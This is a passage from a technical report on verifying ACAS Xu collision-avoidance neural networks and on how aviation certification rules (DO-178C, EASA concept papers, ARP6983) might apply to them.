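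| Networks | Memory to mark the failed boxes | Failed boxes (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu prototype | 974 kB | about 41,000 |
| New, six layers of 50 units | 4.1 kB | about 170 |
| New, layers of 128, 64, 32 and 16 units | 4.0 kB | about 170 |

(The numbers of boxes follow from the memory, since each box takes 24 bytes.)

The first new design has the same layout as the prototype but fails in about 1/240 as many boxes, so the prototype's size did not make its failures unavoidable. The prototype may have failed in more boxes because its designers trained it on an earlier version of the table.

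### Memory and coverage of the hybrid

The hybrid needs little memory at these speeds. The 45 prototype networks occupy 2.4 MB and marking the failed boxes adds less than 1 MB, whereas the full set of tables takes up 4 GB. Damour and colleagues, however, put the networks alone at 150 MB, while Pagetti (2023), presenting the same hybrid approach, gives 3 MB, which fits the number of parameters much better.

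The 24 bytes per box record only the box's location. The controller also needs the table's costs at the box's eight corners. Storing five two-byte costs at each corner takes up to 80 more bytes per box, or about 3 MB more for the prototype. The total would still be far below the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues had estimated to be small enough.

Covering all speeds is harder because the full grid has about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many as for one pair of speeds. If the networks failed at the same rate at every speed, marking the failed boxes would take about 200 MB for the prototype but less than 1 MB for the new designs. The exact tools took 48 to 63 hours to check each set of networks at one pair of speeds, so the full check would take 240 to 320 days of computing, though a program could divide the boxes among many processors.

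Damour and colleagues justify the fixed speeds by arguing that they are usually the worst case and that the advisories are similar if an aircraft flies more slowly. This argument calls for caution because in three of the four collisions that Bak and Tran published, the intruder is at least three times as fast as the ownship. A check at two nearly equal speeds does not cover such cases.

Another gap comes from sensor uncertainty. The check compares only the winning advisories, but the system averages the costs of several possible states. Here is an invented example with two equally likely states:

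| | State A | State B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, clear of conflict | 10 | 13 | 11.5 |
| Table, weak right | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Network, clear of conflict | 10 | 13 | 11.5 |
| Network, weak right | 11 | 10 | 10.5 |

The network and the table choose the same advisory in each of the two states, so both states pass the check. When the costs are averaged across the states, however, the table advises "clear of conflict" and the network advises a weak right turn. To rule out this disagreement, the check would also have to limit the network's errors in the costs.

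Rounding on board would make the hybrid simpler, because the stored part of the table could be a plain list of grid points. The single network that Julian and colleagues trained in 2018 gives the wrong advisory at about 2.5 million of the table's 120 million states. Storing the position and five costs of each of those states would take about 35 MB. The rounded controller would give the table's advisory in every state, without any analysis of ReLUs, as long as the system knows the state exactly.

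The hybrid would also repeat any mistakes in the table.

### Checking the changed system again

A change that removes one counterexample can create others, as happened with the 650 points that fine-tuning damaged. It also invalidates every earlier proof about the same network. N₂,₉ has to satisfy properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues repaired its violation of property 2 in one run, but none of the methods they tried could make it satisfy all five properties at once. Engineers cannot simply combine two separately repaired copies, because each copy has its own weights.

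Repeating the full set of checks for single advisories is practical with current tools. A comparison tool such as ReluDiff could also bound how far a repaired network's outputs differ from the original's in regions where they should not have changed, if the repair keeps the network's layout.

Whole encounters are harder to repair because a corrected advisory sends the aircraft along a new path. Suppose engineers retrain a network to continue the weak left turn at the moment of the late reversal. One second later, the intruder is still almost directly behind, and the network may then output the same strong right turn. The repair has to cover every state on the new path, and the engineers do not know those states in advance.

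A collision also does not show which advisory to correct. In the encounter with 47 consecutive weak right turns, no single turn causes the collision. But both SpecRepair and provable repair need a rule for which advisories are acceptable for each input. The table can provide this rule if following it avoids the collision. A proved control envelope, like the one Teuber and colleagues used for vertical advisories, would be a better standard, but its boundaries are curved and provable repair works on regions with straight edges.

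The remedies therefore differ in how much of the system anyone has checked after the change:

| Remedy | Single advisories | Whole encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on counterexamples | property 2 proved on 28 networks | not checked in the study |
| Provable repair | property 8 proved on ten slices | not checked in the study |
| Longer range or "do not turn" | suggested only | suggested only |
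| Position as two coordinates | used in Horizontal CAS | proved at one pair of speeds, but not as a remedy |
| Rounding on board | property 9 checked on new networks | proved for ownships at 1,000 ft/s or more |
| Hybrid of networks and table | checked in every box at one pair of speeds | compared with the table in simulation |

Rounding combined with a speed limit is the only remedy in the table with a closed-loop proof for the prototype's networks, and it is the quickest to recheck. The proof for fast ownships took about 32 minutes, so engineers could repeat it after every change to the weights. They might not have to repeat all of it, because Bak and Tran's search uses the networks only at rounded states. If a program recorded the rounded states used for each partition, it would have to search again only the partitions where the new weights changed an advisory at one of those states.

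## What certification asks for and what verification can supply

A manufacturer could give a regulator a closed-loop proof, or a record of every state in which the networks and the table disagree. Whether the regulator would accept either depends on rules developed for hand-written software and on new rules for machine learning, which are mostly still drafts.

### The route to approval

The review by Katz and colleagues describes a staged approval process. First, two standards organisations, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, agree on Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS). Their committees include regulators, manufacturers, aircraft operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions. The design team regularly reports its safety and alerting figures to these committees, and other groups often evaluate the system independently.

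The MOPS specify both the required performance and the logic itself, as pseudocode for TCAS and as Julia code for ACAS X. Units from different manufacturers therefore select advisories in the same way.

Next, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a Technical Standard Order (TSO), and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues a European equivalent. These orders specify how to build a compliant unit, and TSO-C219 covers ACAS Xa. The manufacturer then has to show that the unit works on a particular type of aircraft to obtain a type certificate or a supplement to an existing one.

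Most of the evidence comes from simulation and flight. Engineers tuned ACAS X for 15 months, alternating between simulations and adjustments. ACAS Xa later flew across the United States for nine months, and the results led engineers to change its traffic alerts and parts of its tracking software. In service, each unit broadcasts data whenever it issues an advisory, and analysts check these broadcasts for problems. Katz and colleagues discuss neural network verification as a research field, but it is not one of the steps to approval.

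### Equal advisories or equal safety

A manufacturer who wanted to replace the prescribed table with networks could argue that the networks always give the table's advisory. One counterexample would refute this. The single network of 2018 gives a different advisory in 2.07% of the table's states, so the argument fails for that network however well it performs in simulation.

A hybrid of networks and a table can meet this standard. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes such hybrids for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. The researchers ran the networks at every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever the networks were wrong. They argue that the original table is the specification, so exact agreement with it amounts to a complete check of the requirements. As with Jia and Rinard's check, the result holds in flight only if the aircraft's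 software rounds its inputs to the same grid.

The alternative is to argue that the networks are equally safe even where their advisories differ. Section 21.618 of the US aviation regulations allows a manufacturer to deviate from a TSO's performance standard if other design features provide an equivalent level of safety. In simulation, the final array of small networks had marginally fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, which could support this argument. But a regulator could reasonably ask how many of those near collisions the networks themselves caused.

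A manufacturer could also ask the RTCA and EUROCAE committees to put the networks into the MOPS. The weights would then be the prescribed logic for everyone, and engineers could verify them once, before publication.

### Why weights are hard to trace

The manufacturer also has to show that it developed the software properly. The usual guidance is DO-178C, which sorts software into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. At the higher levels, engineers refine the system's requirements step by step into code. They must record links from every requirement to its code and tests, and from every piece of code back to a requirement, which exposes any code that no requirement calls for.

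A neural network lacks a link from its weights to its requirements. The network N₂,₉ has 13,305 parameters, and no engineer could name the requirement that any one of them serves. Property 8 is a requirement for this network, but no particular group of weights implements it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an earlier EASA study, CoDANN II, which called the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". A network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input on the same computer, so the 2026 paper goes too far when it concludes that a neural network does not have the deterministic behaviour that DO-178C assumes.

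Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests run, but this measure is almost meaningless for a network. The code for a ReLU network is a short loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero. A single input that produces both positive and negative sums can run every line, so a test can reach full coverage even if every weight is wrong.

Nobody can trace any of the ACAS X table's 600 million entries to a written requirement either. But the standard prescribes the table, so a manufacturer only has to show that it copied the table correctly.

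Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have made machine learning fit conventional assurance only up to level C, for instance in a system that classifies runway signs. They warn that a wrong collision advisory could be catastrophic, so the networks would probably need a higher level.

### What formal analysis may replace

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets engineers use formal analysis for some of the evidence that normally comes from reviews and tests. The method has to be sound, and the engineers have to justify its assumptions. The avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace (2019) says in its slides that formal methods can eliminate "some, but not all" testing. Tests on the real hardware are still necessary because a proof about the software may not cover the computer that runs it.

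The proofs of property 3 could therefore replace many tests of one requirement in one small region. They would not supply requirements for the rest of the input space, and a verifier that ignores rounding errors might not count as sound. A check of every rounded input avoids both problems if the table is the requirement and the check runs on the aircraft's own type of computer. Engineers could present this check as ordinary testing, because it runs the software on every input the software can receive.

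The verification program may also need qualification. In a conference paper on its approach to AI, EASA (2026) writes that AI-based tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output, but do need it if people rely on the output without that check. By the same reasoning, a verifier would not need qualification for its counterexamples, but would need it for its proofs unless a separate program checks them.

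### EASA's requirements for machine learning

EASA has set out its ideas in most detail in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers Level 1 AI systems, which assist a person, and Level 2 systems, which act automatically under a person's oversight. Level 3, with little or no human intervention, came later. The ACAS Xu networks could belong to Level 1 if a remote pilot flies the turns, and to Level 2 or 3 if the aircraft flies them itself.

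The operational design domain (ODD), a central concept in Issue 02, is the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For ACAS Xu, this would include the permitted distances, angles and speeds. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) quotes EASA's demand for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" and points out that EASA does not specify how to demonstrate such coverage.

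Their own proposal divides each variable into bins and requires at least one test in every combination of bins, except combinations that are impossible or harmless. For VerticalCAS, each bin spans 30 ft of relative altitude, 200 ft/min of the ownship's vertical rate and one second of time. Removing the impossible and harmless combinations reduced the space by about 60%.

As Stefani and colleagues acknowledge, covering every bin does not guarantee correct behaviour. If a tester divides the input range of the three-unit network from earlier into ten equal bins and tests the midpoint of each, every bin is covered, but the tests miss the spike between 0.50 and 0.52.

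According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA also requires quantifiable bounds on generalisation, meaning how well a model's performance carries over to inputs outside its training data. A typical bound states that, with probability 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

for n test inputs drawn independently from the conditions of use. With 1.5 million inputs and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.1 percentage points. If the network makes no errors at all, the bound improves to about 3/n, or two errors per million. But if the inputs are random states from the full ACAS Xu table, that still allows up to 240 wrong states among 120 million. Since a program could check all 120 million in about a minute, sampling has little advantage here.

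EASA also accepts a role for formal methods. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) list its Level 1 concept paper among the documents that advocate using them to meet the requirements, both during training and when verifying the final model. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover which tools and methods to use.

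### Drafts, plans and a standard in preparation

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for what EASA calls AI trustworthiness, in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the consultation would last three months, but comments closed in March 2026. By September, according to AVweb, EASA had still not responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

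In June 2026, EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) describes it as "an important vector of exploration". Comments were due by 12 August.

In a paper for a meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA summarises its demands. A system must work "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain", and a model must meet "generalisation and robustness properties". Regulators should also ask whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". In the paper, EASA lists robustness testing among the evidence but does not mention formal verification.

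The American standards organisation SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aviation products that contain AI. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives December 2026 as the target date. The first edition concentrates on supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. That scope would include networks trained to copy a table, but not robots trained by reinforcement learning.

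| Document | Status in October 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | published March 2024 | no, guidance |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | comments closed in March 2026 | no, a proposal |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | comments closed in August 2026 | no, a consultation draft |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | in development | no, and voluntary unless regulators adopt it |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | published 2024 | no, a plan |

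The FAA's roadmap distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in service. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) recommends that early applications use fixed systems within a defined operational design domain. The ACAS Xu prototype networks are fixed after training.

The FAA has also funded work on a different approach. In a report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues base the safety case for an AI system that aligns aircraft with the runway on Overarching Properties. This requires showing that the specified behaviour is what people need, that the system meets the specification, and that anything extra in the system is harmless. Comparing a neural network with the table it compresses addresses only the second requirement.

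### The EASA and Collins Aerospace study

In their joint study *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA, April 2023), EASA and Collins Aerospace tested formal methods on a real product, a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Ground staff use the estimate to plan maintenance.

EASA reports that formal methods could assess the model's stability, its robustness and whether it behaved as intended, all of which bear on certification objectives in Issue 02. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023), which deals with the same kind of network, turns such requirements into mathematical properties. Stability, for example, can take the form

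|x − x′| ≤ δ implies |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

so a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the estimate.

Collision avoidance needs a different version of this property because the system must switch from a left turn to a right turn somewhere, and at that boundary even the smallest change in the input can change the advisory. Engineers could instead limit how fast the costs change, but the table's penalty for ending an alert early is designed to change abruptly.

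The study is also weaker evidence for collision avoidance because a bad maintenance estimate usually leaves time for an inspection. EASA itself concludes that the tools need to scale better. Stefani and colleagues add that the study checked coverage of the operating domain only for combinations of a few categories and judged the result by eye.

In slides about the project, Collins Aerospace (2023) compares inputs near the edge of the operating domain with the abnormal inputs that DO-178C requires engineers to test. This matters for ACAS Xu because most failures in random simulation involve an ownship near its minimum speed. EASA later chose drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu as one of three test cases for MLEAP, a research project on approving machine learning.

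### From a collision to a decision

No regulator is known to have ruled on any of the published collisions, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for the prototype networks, and its engineers find the encounter in which the system turns a slow ownship back into the intruder's path. The ownship flies at 114 ft/s and the intruder at 1,100 ft/s, and they would pass about 4,260 ft apart if both flew straight.

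The engineers would replay the encounter first with the complete system, and then with the prescribed table in place of the networks. If the table causes the same collision, the fault is in the standard, and the RTCA and EUROCAE committees have to deal with it. These committees already receive test results. For example, Reliable Robotics flew FAA-funded tests of an ACAS X-based system for unmanned aircraft, and AVweb reports that the data went to two RTCA committees.

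If only the networks cause the collision, the manufacturer has four options.

The encounter could become a new requirement for all encounters of its kind. For example, if two aircraft would pass at least 4,000 ft apart in straight flight, the system must not bring them within 500 ft of each other. The manufacturer could adopt this requirement for its own product, but only the committees could add it to the MOPS. They would probably restrict it to intruders that fly straight.

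The manufacturer could propose an operating limit, and the regulator would decide whether to approve the aircraft with it. A minimum ownship speed of 150 ft/s would exclude this encounter, but Bak and Tran also found collisions at much higher speeds. The limit could instead keep the ownship below 10,000 ft, where US rules generally limit aircraft to an indicated speed of 250 knots, or less than about 500 ft/s through the air. That would exclude three of the four published encounters, but not the late reversal, because its intruder flies at only 390 ft/s.

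The manufacturer could change the design by retraining the networks or storing part of the table. It would choose the repair itself, but the regulator would need new evidence for the changed system.

The manufacturer could argue that the risk is acceptable because the encounter is so rare. If an encounter model gave such failures a probability of one in 100 million encounters, they would cause one near mid-air collision in 6.1 billion flight hours, based on the rate of one encounter per 61 flight hours in the American radar recordings. Fewer than one in ten near mid-air collisions is an actual collision, so the collision rate would be less than one in 61 billion hours. Katz and colleagues put the current rate for jet airliners at about one in 650 million hours, so these failures would increase it by about 1% at most.

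A regulator could accept such a figure, but the probability in this example is invented, and the recordings are from 2007 and 2008. A real estimate would need data on how often slow unmanned aircraft meet very fast traffic. It would also have to include every similar failure, because the published encounter is only one point in a larger region.

### Proof or statistics

Christensen and colleagues consider statistical testing insufficient because no finite set of tests can show that a network is correct throughout a large input space. Stefani and colleagues likewise pursue "strict, likelihood-agnostic completeness", in which rare combinations of conditions need testing as much as common ones. On this view, a manufacturer should check every case if it can.

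The opposing view is that safety depends on how often failures happen, so engineers should concentrate on the conditions that aircraft actually meet. TCAS is a strong precedent for this view. Regulators accepted it based on simulations, flight tests and monitoring, and it has prevented collisions, though it also causes a few. EASA's principle that assurance should be "commensurate with the safety risk" is compatible with this view. No system could meet a requirement to prove that near mid-air collisions never happen, because a fast intruder can always chase a slower ownship.

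Monitoring, however, is slow to reveal rare events. Jet airliners fly about 75 million hours a year, so a rate of one collision per 650 million hours would mean a collision roughly every nine years. That is too long to wait for collisions to reveal a fault in new logic. Analysts could study the advisories that aircraft broadcast and look for turns towards an intruder that would have passed safely, but they would see a rare fault only after an aircraft had encountered it.

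When networks compress a table, there is a strong case for comparing their outputs with the table at every grid point, because running them takes so little computation. That comparison would not show that the table itself is safe. Nobody has a comparable proof for the ACAS Xu networks in encounters with sensor errors, pilots who respond late and intruders that turn, so manufacturers would still have to rely largely on simulation and flight tests for those encounters.

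No regulator appears to have faced this choice for collision avoidance so far. The systems that Katz and colleagues describe as accepted, TCAS and ACAS X, use rules and tables. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still presented their hybrids as a possible route to certification. No authority seems to have certified collision avoidance logic that runs on a neural network.
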